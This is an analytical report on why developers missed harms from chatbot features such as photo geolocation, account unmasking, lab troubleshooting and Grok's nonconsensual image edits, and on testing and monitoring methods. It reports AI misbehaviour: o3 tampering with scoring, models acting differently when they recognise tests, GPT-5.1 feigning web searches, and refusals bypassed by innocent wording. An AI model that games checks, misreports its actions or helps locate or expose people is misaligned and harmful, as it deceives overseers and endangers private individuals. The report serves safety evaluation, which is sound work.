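Image-based troubleshooting does not appear to have been the deciding factor in the "High" classification. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on the 350 virology questions, and GPT-4o would have qualified if beating the human average on them had been enough. The results on text were also mixed, with every model scoring below the median expert on open questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

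The new product was better at finding and combining sources. At OpenAI's invitation, SecureBio tested a version that would not refuse requests. This version did no better than o3 on 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, or on ten that o3 could answer. But on ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio considered this ability particularly useful to a malicious user. The larger risk in July 2025 may therefore have come from web search, with the photographs adding little.

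Seven other experts each used the model for three to five hours. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could set a partly trained person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

Most people who ask why a virus experiment failed are students, doctors or scientists, and the safeguards that follow from a precautionary classification hold up their work by blocking the question. Blocking is easier to justify here than for a question about a street scene, because the worst outcome is much worse. The trial's disappointing results, published seven months later, don't show that OpenAI was wrong to be careful. The trial tested models that have since been replaced, and its results did not rule out that those models more than doubled the chance of success on a typical task.

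In August 2025, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification, again without definitive evidence. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year, because none of the three companies could rule out that its models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

Anthropic has since tested how much its models help people with doctorates. According to Hindustan Times, experts using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. These experts were writing plans, so the results don't show whether a photograph of a failed experiment would have helped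 them find the error.

Developers also differ in whether they test for this risk with images. OpenAI's July 2025 tests included them. For Beam, its first model that anyone can download, Reflection AI used only the VCT's text questions and left out the 172 that need an image. This is reasonable for a model that works only with text, but if a later version accepts photographs, a score on the text questions would not measure how well it handles the image questions.

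## Why some of these harms were first noticed by the public

Biosecurity specialists didn't wait for anyone to misuse chatbots before testing whether they could troubleshoot laboratory work. But OpenAI had not yet published a test of o3's ability to work out where a photo was taken when ordinary ChatGPT users drew attention to it. The table compares these two harms with the other three.

| Feature and harm | What reasoning added | Who is harmed | Who warned first | Developer's published test | Response |
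|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image upload: locating photographs | Some accuracy, and the choice of details to enlarge | People hiding where they live or have been | OpenAI, in 2023 | One for GPT-4V, none for o3 | OpenAI defended the benefits; no sign of a general block |
| Web search: profiling named people | Longer series of useful searches | Private people with traces on many websites | OpenAI, with deep research | Yes, of refusals | Refusal training, a blocklist and monitoring |
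| Web search: unmasking pseudonymous accounts | Better judgement of which matches to trust | Pseudonymous writers, and people wrongly named | Academic researchers | None apparent | Anthropic clarified the consent terms for its interviews |
| Image upload: wrong answers about photographs | More answers, but not clearly more correct ones | People wrongly named, and readers misled about events | OpenAI on naming people, journalists on news pictures | Refusals to name people, but not how often names are wrong | Some companies disputed the journalists' tests |
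| Image upload: troubleshooting laboratory work | Probably part of o3's lead over virologists | Potentially many people, in an outbreak | Biosecurity specialists | Yes, on virology questions with images | Stronger safeguards from July 2025, as a precaution |

Ordinary users drew attention to only one of the five harms, which was that models could work out where a photo was taken. Academics showed that models could unmask accounts, and journalists found most of the mistakes about photographs. OpenAI had already called photo locating a privacy risk in 2023, but it published no new test of it when a stronger model arrived, and the reason for this needs explaining.

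The size of the improvement doesn't explain which harm the public noticed. Reasoning seems to have helped most with unmasking anonymous accounts, but users didn't make a trend of that. It helped less with locating photographs, where older tools were already good. In 500 tests that Bellingcat ran in June 2025, o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens, an image search tool that investigators already relied on, beat most of the other models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

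Using chatbots to find where a photo was taken spread because anyone could try it and check the result. Users know where they took their own holiday pictures, so they can tell at once whether the chatbot is right. They usually can't check whether a chatbot has correctly named the person behind a pseudonymous account. Few people run virus experiments, so few could test a chatbot with a photo of a failed one.

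### Which tests OpenAI repeated

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V reported that the model usually couldn't locate a photograph more precisely than its city, and OpenAI published no newer result on this with o3. It may have relied on the old result, but that doesn't explain why it went back to other subjects from the same card and not this one.

In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI had also dismissed the effect of image input on biological risk. By April 2025, it was testing o3 and o4-mini on virology questions with images. It published the results in the models' system card, which has no geolocation test. It also retested whether its models would refuse to identify people.

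OpenAI had a standing reason to repeat each of these tests. It trained its models not to identify people, so it had to check that each new model followed that rule. Its framework for severe risks has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before a release, OpenAI has to decide whether the model reaches the "High" level in any of them. Working out where a photo was taken didn't fall under any tracked category, and no published rule required the models to refuse to do it, so nothing obvious in OpenAI's procedures would have prompted a new test.

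The outside assessors that OpenAI named had similar priorities. METR spent 15 days testing what early versions of the models could do autonomously, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs set hacking challenges. The US AI Safety Institute examined cyber and biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute examined both as well, along with chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The card doesn't describe any of them as examining privacy.

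These priorities are defensible. An engineered virus could kill a great many people, while working out where a photograph was taken usually puts one person at risk, and outside experts have limited time before a release. But a focus on catastrophe can't fully explain the missing test, because the o3 card also covers many everyday harms. One test uses more than 600 prompts to check whether the models answer people with typically male and female names differently. A geolocation test would not have been a great burden either, since Shi and colleagues later ran 525 photographs through a model with web search for less than $100.

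The most likely explanation is a combination of the old result and the way OpenAI organised its testing. The company repeated tests that belonged to an existing rule or category, and wrote new tests for new products such as deep research. Putting a better model behind the image upload button did not create a new product and, for geolocation, gave OpenAI no reason to check an existing rule.

### Innocent questions and closed-book tests

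OpenAI's refusal tests would have been poorly suited to the question "where was this taken?" because tourists ask it too, and developers don't want a model to refuse them. o3's perfect scores for refusing requests for sensitive personal data therefore didn't show whether it would work out where a holiday photo was taken.

The outside testers looking for unsafe answers about images may have had the same difficulty. A tester who uploaded a street scene and got back the name of the right street could easily have thought the model was being helpful.

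Innocent wording also helps to explain how Li got round the models' refusals when identifying interviewed scientists. It doesn't explain why Grok disclosed home addresses, because a request made up of a private person's name and the word "address" is easy to recognise.

The difficulty with refusals explains why one type of test missed photo locating, but OpenAI also had capability evaluations. A developer can measure how well a model answers a question even when the question is innocent. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4V without forbidding anything.

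Developers may also miss a harm that needs several features if they test each feature separately. For one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's o3 card reports only results without browsing. OpenAI had a good reason for this, because a model that can look up the answers may score well without being able to solve the challenges, a problem known as contamination. But a stalker can use the model with web search, so tests without it may not show how much the model could help them.

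The card does include some tests with web search, which had varying effects. On questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, OpenAI reports that browsing gave the release candidate of o3 a 7% gain and o4-mini none. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the only model to beat the median expert was a version of o3 that could browse and that OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests.

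In a small test by Luo and colleagues, web search roughly doubled how often o3 could narrow a street scene down to the right few streets. But the 16% it reached without any tools is already high enough to worry about. A test of image upload alone would have revealed this, so testing image upload and web search separately might have led OpenAI to underestimate the ability, but not to miss it.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

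The public also tries far more prompts than a developer can. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 prompts on average, and its developer tests it on 10,000 prompts like the ones users send. The chance that the behaviour appears at least once is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the developer will probably miss it. If users send the model 10 million prompts, the behaviour should occur about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release, the developer would need to test about 300,000 prompts.

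Many published tests use far fewer than 10,000 prompts. OpenAI notes that its test category for extremist propaganda has only 30 prompts. o4-mini refused 28 of them, and o3 refused all 30. But a model that wrongly answers nearly 10% of such requests would still refuse all 30 about one time in 20.

The calculation assumes that the developer's prompts resemble what users will ask. In practice, bad behaviour is often concentrated in certain tasks. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts overall, but on one programming task it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. A developer could therefore run thousands of tests on other tasks and miss cheating that would show up within a few attempts at that one. Millions of users help to find such behaviour because their requests are varied as well as numerous.

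Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose phone number chatbots gave to strangers, was probably harmed by this sort of rare behaviour. No developer would have thought to test for his number, and a random sample of business enquiries would almost certainly have missed it.

o3 could locate photos often enough that OpenAI would not have needed a large number of users to discover the ability. If o3 gets 16% of street scenes right without tools, its chance of locating at least one of ten pictures correctly is more than 80%. OpenAI also already had the idea, since GPT-4V's early testers had typed "where is this?" The large number of users does explain why the trend spread so fast.

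### Whether the harms were foreseen

A harsher view is that OpenAI and other developers knew about these harms because people had warned them, but had other priorities or preferred not to act. The case for this view is strong for photo locating, because OpenAI itself gave the first warning in September 2023.

In December of that year, the privacy blogger Dissent (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts*, reposted a report by Geoff Brumfiel on a program called PIGEON. Three Stanford graduate students had built it to locate Google Street View pictures, but it also accurately guessed the locations of most of a few personal photographs it had not been given before. In *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) expected such programs to improve and wrote that even an imperfect one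 had "some pretty profound privacy implications".

In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the warning closest to what later happened. They presented the paper at a conference in November 2024, five months before o3's release. They studied general models of the kind behind consumer chatbots and called the widespread use of such models to locate photos "an immediate privacy risk, rather than merely a theoretical future concern".

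Mendes and colleagues used 1,000 test conversations with GPT-4V, the model whose limits had reassured OpenAI. They recorded how precisely each answer revealed a location, and tested whether another model could detect when the conversation had revealed too much. Existing models with suitable instructions did this about as well as specially trained ones when the limit was set at a country or city. Detecting that an answer had revealed a restaurant or building seemed to require extra training.

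By the time OpenAI released o3, it had its own warning, a published warning about one of its models, and a partial remedy to consider. On the harsher view, a better test would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already knew enough about the risk and didn't consider it important. After the trend began, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of visual reasoning in a statement, which is consistent with that view.

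The warnings look clearer in hindsight. PIGEON was a specialised program that most people couldn't use, and it placed a campsite in Yellowstone about 35 miles from its true location. Other warnings were too general for developers to know what to test. Alfaro recalls in *Some People Are Using OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini to Find the Location* that privacy experts have warned people for years not to share anything they aren't willing to make fully public, which is sensible advice but applies to almost everything on the internet.

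Researchers also disagreed about how well the general models could locate photos. *Mission: Impossible* (2025) called this use of the models an "emerging threat" because it requires no technical expertise, but found that their accuracy was often low. Even Mendes and colleagues described the models' skill as somewhat surprising.

Experts who couldn't use o3 before its release can reasonably say that its accuracy surprised them. OpenAI, however, could have measured that accuracy with a few hundred photographs at any point during testing, and it had once considered the question important enough to test. The harsher view is therefore right that OpenAI had enough warning to test again. It is harder to judge whether the company was unwilling to act, because it may have tested o3 privately and decided that the benefits were worth the risk.

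The same view explains the other harms less well. OpenAI acted on its own warnings about deep research and laboratory work, so it wasn't generally unwilling to look for risks. Researchers had known since the Netflix study that a few details could identify someone, but the evidence that an inexpensive agent could do it from ordinary forum comments came much later. Nobody seems to have predicted that a chatbot would give an engineer's phone number to people looking for a pharmacy.

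### A Chinese exam and Grok's picture editing

In June 2025, Chinese technology companies restricted their chatbots to prevent a harm they had foreseen. About 13.4 million students were taking the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and a chatbot that could read and solve a photographed question would have been an obvious way to cheat. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, according to Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao kept the feature but wouldn't answer questions about a picture of a test paper.

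Photo recognition is much more useful for cheating if the model can also solve the problem, so better reasoning presumably made this harm worse too. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the companies planned similar restrictions for the 2026 exam, blocking photo-based questions only during exam hours and leaving everyday questions available. It is unclear how much cheating this prevents, since exam centres already ban phones and the authorities use signal jammers.

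The exam was also an unusually easy case. Everybody knew the dates, test papers are fairly easy to recognise, and honest users lost very little. A stalker may upload a photograph on any day of the year, and it looks like everyone else's. Switching off image upload would stop him from finding out where the photograph was taken this way, but it would also prevent a blind user from using the feature to read a menu. The Chinese companies' success shows that developers can restrict a popular feature when they want to, but it doesn't give OpenAI a solution that would affect honest users as little.

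Grok's sexualised edits of photographs show what can happen when a company doesn't act on a warning. In May 2025, an investigation found that Grok was responding to requests such as "remove her clothes" by posting altered pictures publicly on X. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, Grok then began to refuse similar requests.

In August, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Fifteen organisations asked US authorities to investigate it in a letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). They noted that the setting did not yet work on uploaded photographs of real people, but warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

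At the end of the year, X added a tool that let users edit pictures of real people with a short written request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. SpaceDaily reports that 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The campaign group's figure may be higher partly because it also includes men and children and comes from a statistical model. On either estimate, the behaviour was so common that an ordinary test would have found it.

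Grok didn't need better reasoning to do this. Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote that the August version had been a separate app that made it harder to use real photographs, whereas X users could now command Grok's account in a public feed. The main change was that people could use the ability more easily and more people would see the result.

xAI restricted Grok only after the pictures had spread. On 9 January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. xAI had already made Grok refuse some of these requests in 2025, so it had known about both the harm and at least one way to reduce it.

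The European Commission opened an investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images* quotes the Commission's statement that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features, including whether X had sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them.

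*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Act mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the company removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. Her account of the motives is opinion, and parts of her case rest on allegations in lawsuits. The omission of Grok is stronger evidence because other people can check the reports.

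The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) records that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Fines may influence a company that knows about a harm and tolerates it, but further testing would not. The fifteen organisations had already told xAI's regulators what would happen if xAI lifted the limit on real photographs. In contrast, before April 2025 only OpenAI and outside testers of early versions could have known how accurately o3 would locate a picture of somebody's street.

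## Tests that could find such harms before release

OpenAI had tested geolocation in 2023, so the simplest way to learn how well o3 could identify where photographs were taken was to run that test again. A developer could repeat its capability evaluations on every new model, with all the tools that users will have, and decide in advance what score triggers a review. OpenAI already does this for severe biological, chemical and cyber risks. Developers could do the same for less severe harms, with milder consequences when a model reaches the score.

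### A repeated geolocation test

The developer first needs photographs that nobody has published. A model with web search might find a published picture with its caption, or might have seen it in training. Luo and colleagues have put DoxBench online, so it will become less reliable as a test of new models. About 500 new pictures from several countries would be enough, if they include homes and back gardens as well as streets. The developer should also remove the coordinates from the files and hide the tester's location, because Simon Willison found that o3 had access to his location in his first trial.

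The wording of the question also affects the result. When Luo's team asked the November 2024 version of GPT-4o "Where is it?", it located 6% of the pictures to within 1,850 feet. The total rises to about 16% if it includes pictures the model located only when told to reason about the clues first. That is slightly more than the 14.7% that o3 located when asked the plain question. Developers testing what a model can do should therefore try several wordings and count the best result.

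The developer could reuse the hit rate within 1,850 feet as the error measure, and also report the answer rate and the median error. A hit rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way with 500 pictures, but nine points with 50, which is too wide to tell a worrying model from a harmless one.

A sensible trigger might be 12%, twice what the inexperienced people on Mechanical Turk scored. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, but the developer should set it before seeing any results, because it is easy to find reasons why a high score isn't so bad. o3 exceeded 12% even without tools. GPT-4o would probably have exceeded it too, five months before o3 came out.

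If a model passed the trigger, somebody with the authority to delay the release would have to choose between releasing it unchanged, making its answers about homes less precise, training it to refuse users who reveal that they are looking for a person, and postponing the launch. For o3, refusing all requests to locate pictures would have been hard to justify, because the instruction that stopped it from locating private pictures also made it refuse about two thirds of the harmless ones. Even if OpenAI had released o3 unchanged, a published score would have let organisations that help stalking victims warn people before the trend started.

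Repeated testing would probably have caught models' ability to work out where a photo was taken, and OpenAI's repeated virology tests tracked its models' progress with laboratory images. But repeated testing can't find a harm that nobody has written a test for, and no developer appears to have had a test for unmasking pseudonymous accounts. Microsoft's red team explains in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that safety benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, so when a model gains a new ability, testers have to explore what it could do before they can write a benchmark. The team did this for persuasion after the latest models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots.

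### Choosing which features to test together

Microsoft's team also found that complexity often arises in the whole system, not just in the model. That is a reason to test features together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A chatbot with image upload, web search, code, memory of earlier chats, a connection to the user's email, and image editing has 15 pairs of features and 20 triples. With ten features, there would be 45 pairs and 120 triples.

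Most combinations don't need a special test. A developer could choose which ones to test by asking what each might reveal about people who aren't using the chatbot. Users have some control over what they upload about themselves, but a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads has none. The table applies this question to six of the 35 combinations.

| Combination | What it might reveal about someone else | Priority |
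|---|---|---|
| Image upload and web search | Where a stranger lives or spends time | High |
| Web search and code | Which of many pseudonymous accounts belongs to a named person | High |
| Email and web search | What friends and colleagues have written to the user in private | High |
| Image upload and image editing | Nothing true, but possibly a false face or a fake nude | High |
| Image upload, web search and memory | A stranger's routine, from pictures uploaded over several weeks | Medium |
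| Memory and code | Mostly facts about the user | Low |

The developer should also ask what a combination could falsely show about someone, as the image-editing row illustrates. That question would still miss laboratory troubleshooting, because a picture of a failed experiment reveals nothing about anyone. Developers would need a separate question for such harms, such as what the user could now make or do.

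Once a developer has chosen a pair of features to test, it should run the same tasks with each feature alone and then with both. When Luo and colleagues tested o3 on locating photos, the hit rate rose from 16% with pictures alone to 34% with pictures and web search. Because web search raised the hit rate, restricting searches based on pictures of private homes might have given some protection. If the rate had stayed the same, a safeguard on web search would not have helped.

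In hindsight, the method gives high priority to the pairs behind photo locating, the Gmail leak and Grok's edited pictures. But the right pairs are easy to choose when the harms are already known, and nobody seems to have measured how many unknown harms this approach finds. The method requires very little work, since a small team could go through 35 combinations in an afternoon and test only the worst.

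### Testers who know how the harm happens

A developer's own staff may not know what a stalker would try. When OpenAI tested GPT-4V in 2023, it reported outside experts' findings in six areas: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses specific to images. Identifying where a photo was taken was not among them, so OpenAI's published judgement that the model could rarely narrow a location further than the city seems to have come from its own evaluation.

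Investigators who locate photographs for a living would have known which pictures to try. Advocates for stalking victims could have explained what a stalker already knows. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the person in the picture, not even her name. But a former partner may know which towns she has relatives in, what car she drives and where she could find work. If a model narrows a picture down to three possible towns, he can then work out which one it is. An advocate would probably have suggested a test in which the user supplies such facts along with the picture.

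A stalker once found a Japanese singer's address with the help of a reflection in her eyes in a photograph. This case led Luo's team to include pictures with reflections in DoxBench, to test whether models could do something similar. The models rarely located these pictures to within 1,850 feet. This result is also useful, because it lets developers worry less about this particular risk.

The virology test described earlier is the best evidence for using experts, because virologists knew that troubleshooting matters more than textbook facts. There is less evidence about how to brief them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories.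 The paper calls risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" and concludes that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

Researchers rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A language model then generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five other models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very precisely than at the middle level of detail. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included formal definitions.

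The attackers in this experiment were language models, and an attack succeeded if it got a harmful answer, whether or not the kind of harm was new. The results are therefore only a rough guide to briefing human experts. They do suggest giving an advocate both an open request, such as "find any way this product could hurt the people you work with", and a few precise tasks, such as "find out where the woman in these five pictures lives".

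Experts would probably have caught the use of models to work out where photos were taken, and Grok's disclosure of addresses. They would have been less likely to predict that a chatbot would give an engineer's phone number to a pharmacy's customers, because no profession deals with that problem. Experts are also few and busy, and what they know comes from past cases.

### Early access, and replaying old conversations

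Ordinary users try things that experts and developers haven't thought of, so a developer can let a limited group use a model before its general release. Over three months in 2023, OpenAI gave more than 1,000 people early access to GPT-4V. It then examined samples of their conversations from July and August to learn how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

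In the sample of early-access prompts, 20% were general questions such as "where is this?" A closer look revealed requests for diagnoses and medication advice, and several privacy concerns. OpenAI used the findings to improve its tests and safeguards. This is good evidence that early access shows a developer what people want from a feature, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 20% asked where a picture was taken, or how precise the answers were.

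Those two numbers would have made the trial much more useful for later models. Suppose 1,000 testers each upload ten pictures, and one question in 100 asks where a picture was taken, giving the developer 100 such questions. If GPT-4V named a street in two of its answers and a new model did so in 20, the change would be obvious, even if every tester was asking about a holiday. But the developer would have to examine the answers, because the questions would look the same as before.

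*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI more recently found problems through limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. But these failures were unwanted actions by the model itself, which users have good reason to report.

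A user has much less reason to report an answer that harms someone else. Automated reviews of conversations have the same problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one of them, ChatGPT had helped to write what may have been a scam message asking for a gift card. The system flagged it only because the user also seemed distressed, which Sheahan called "a fortunate catch". This method would probably miss a stalker who got the right street from a model, because he would be happy with the answer.

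OpenAI has also developed a way to get some of the benefits of early access without giving anyone access. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Other models then searched the new answers for known and unknown types of misbehaviour.

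A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and one advantage of replayed conversations is that they are harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from several ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5.4%.

When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For forbidden content, where the team could compare methods, the replays got the direction right in 92% of cases and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

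The replays would also have revealed one new problem before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the team's automated audit found this in the replayed conversations. But the audit found it afterwards, when the team already knew about the problem, so they count it as limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They suspect the main cause was generating the replayed answers through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, which they have since addressed.

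The method has a more basic gap for harms involving photographs. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, which presumably removed most or all of those with uploaded pictures. Even with pictures included, replays can only use questions that people asked the old model. If that model can identify only the city where a photo was taken, few users will ask it for the house number. The team also warns that its results don't show that the method would work when a model suddenly gains new abilities. o3 gained such abilities when it combined search with image tools.

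### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer that already knows which behaviour to look for can sometimes estimate how often it will occur, even if it never occurs in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for this based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

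A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. If it refuses a request 999 times and complies once, the prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. A test that tries each prompt once will usually record a refusal for this prompt, just as it would for one that never works. Jones and colleagues measure the probability for each prompt, then use the highest ones to estimate the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

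They first convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

S(ψ) is that share. The team finds *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in 100,000 or in a million.

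Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that tested only 1,000 prompts and saw only refusals would therefore have good reason to expect harmful responses after release.

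Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

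A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a behaviour that will happen every day from one that may never happen. Scale is the larger uncertainty, because the team's forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as it had tested, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions. The method also assumes that users will send prompts like those in the test, but people who want a forbidden answer will change their wording until something works.

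In these cases, the method would be most useful for checking refusals. o3 refused all 30 requests for extremist propaganda in one OpenAI test, and the elicitation probabilities would show whether those refusals were nearly certain or partly due to chance. A developer could do the same with requests for private home addresses, but photo locating was so common that it didn't need a forecast.

The method also cannot discover a harm, because someone must first define the behaviour to count. If Google or OpenAI had thought that chatbots might give out a private person's phone number as a company's, it could have asked its chatbot for the numbers of thousands of small businesses, checked the answers and estimated how often this happens.

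### Asking language models for misuses

Language models might supply some of the missing ideas. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that use them for this. AHA! generates examples of how a proposed AI product could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen lists possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Farsight finds reports of past incidents relevant to a planned product, then helps its designer explore who might use it and who it might hurt.

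Developers also use models to carry out test attacks. Google has some Gemini models play attackers in natural conversations while others judge the answers. It writes in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that this automated red teaming found new problems before release and helped it write its policies. The claim is plausible, but Google doesn't say how many problems it found or whether human testers had missed them.

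No published study seems to have directly measured how well experts and language models can predict such harms. A fair test would give a panel of experts and a language model the same description of a product, such as ChatGPT shortly before o3, and have each list likely harms. Judges who didn't know which list was which could then compare both lists with the harms that occurred. The model would have to be trained before those harms became known, because otherwise its training data might describe them.

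Models may miss harms that arise from several features or circumstances at once. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) used scenarios written by GPT-4 because each kept to one type of harm, while scenarios written by people tended to mix several. That made the GPT-4 scenarios easier to discuss with members of the public, but it is a disadvantage for finding new harms. A person might think of a mixed case, such as a burglar who learns a teacher's address from one page and her running timetable from another. A developer could ask the model for such mixtures, but someone has to write that instruction, as Feffer and colleagues' results illustrate.

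Simulated users may be more useful than lists of prompts. One model could play a jealous former partner who asks a series of innocent questions about a photograph without mentioning his purpose, while another records how much the answers reveal. This would catch harms that a refusal test misses because no single question looks suspicious, but only if the second model judges the whole conversation instead of each answer separately.

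Asking models to list possible misuses would have added little for working out where a photo was taken, because OpenAI had already described that misuse in 2023. There was still no published measurement of it in April 2025. Such a list would probably have helped more with the unmasking of pseudonymous accounts, for which developers apparently had no test.

### Cost, secrecy and refusals

The most practical objection to these tests is that they take time and money. Most of the money would go to taking the photographs, paying experts and reviewing the results. Running the tests would cost little. At the 12 to 18 cents a picture that Shi and colleagues paid, a developer could put 500 photographs through a model four times, with different tools switched on, for less than $400. Delaying a release also affects people who would benefit from the new model. A reasonable compromise is to run the automated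 tests on every model and bring in experts when a score passes its trigger or the product gets a new feature.

People could also learn how to misuse a model from published tests. This concern is weak for photo locating, which users worked out for themselves within a day, and much stronger for virology. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers withhold testers' instructions to prevent misuse, but argue that red-teaming results are impossible to interpret without them. They want developers to at least describe the instructions in general terms, such as how long they were, how precisely they named the risk and whether they gave examples. A developer could publish that description with the score and show the full instructions only to outside auditors.

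Journalists have the strongest reason to worry about more testing, because a developer that measures a harm may respond by refusing every request that resembles it. An investigator checking whether a video of an air strike was filmed in the town its poster claims asks the same question as a stalker, namely where it was filmed. The developer should therefore include legitimate requests in the same test, using news pictures supplied by people who verify them, and decide in advance what share of these requests a safeguard may block. A limit of 5% of harmless requests would rule out the refusal instruction that Luo and colleagues tried on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same instruction would meet the limit on GPT-4.1, but there it failed to protect more than half of the most private pictures. The developer would then have to look for a better safeguard, or release the model without one and publish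 the reason.

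## Finding such harms sooner after release

Some harms will get past any test, so a developer also has to notice them quickly after release. The developer already holds the best evidence, because every conversation goes through its servers. But there are millions of conversations a day, many of them private, and having staff read them would itself be an intrusion.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

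Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to study how people use Claude without staff having to read the conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out anything private. A chat about a picture of a side street in Lisbon might become "the user wants to know where a photograph was taken". Clio converts these summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings. A second model writes a title and a short description for each group, and arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen headings. An analyst can explore the groups on a map, coloured by size, growth or how worrying the conversations seem.

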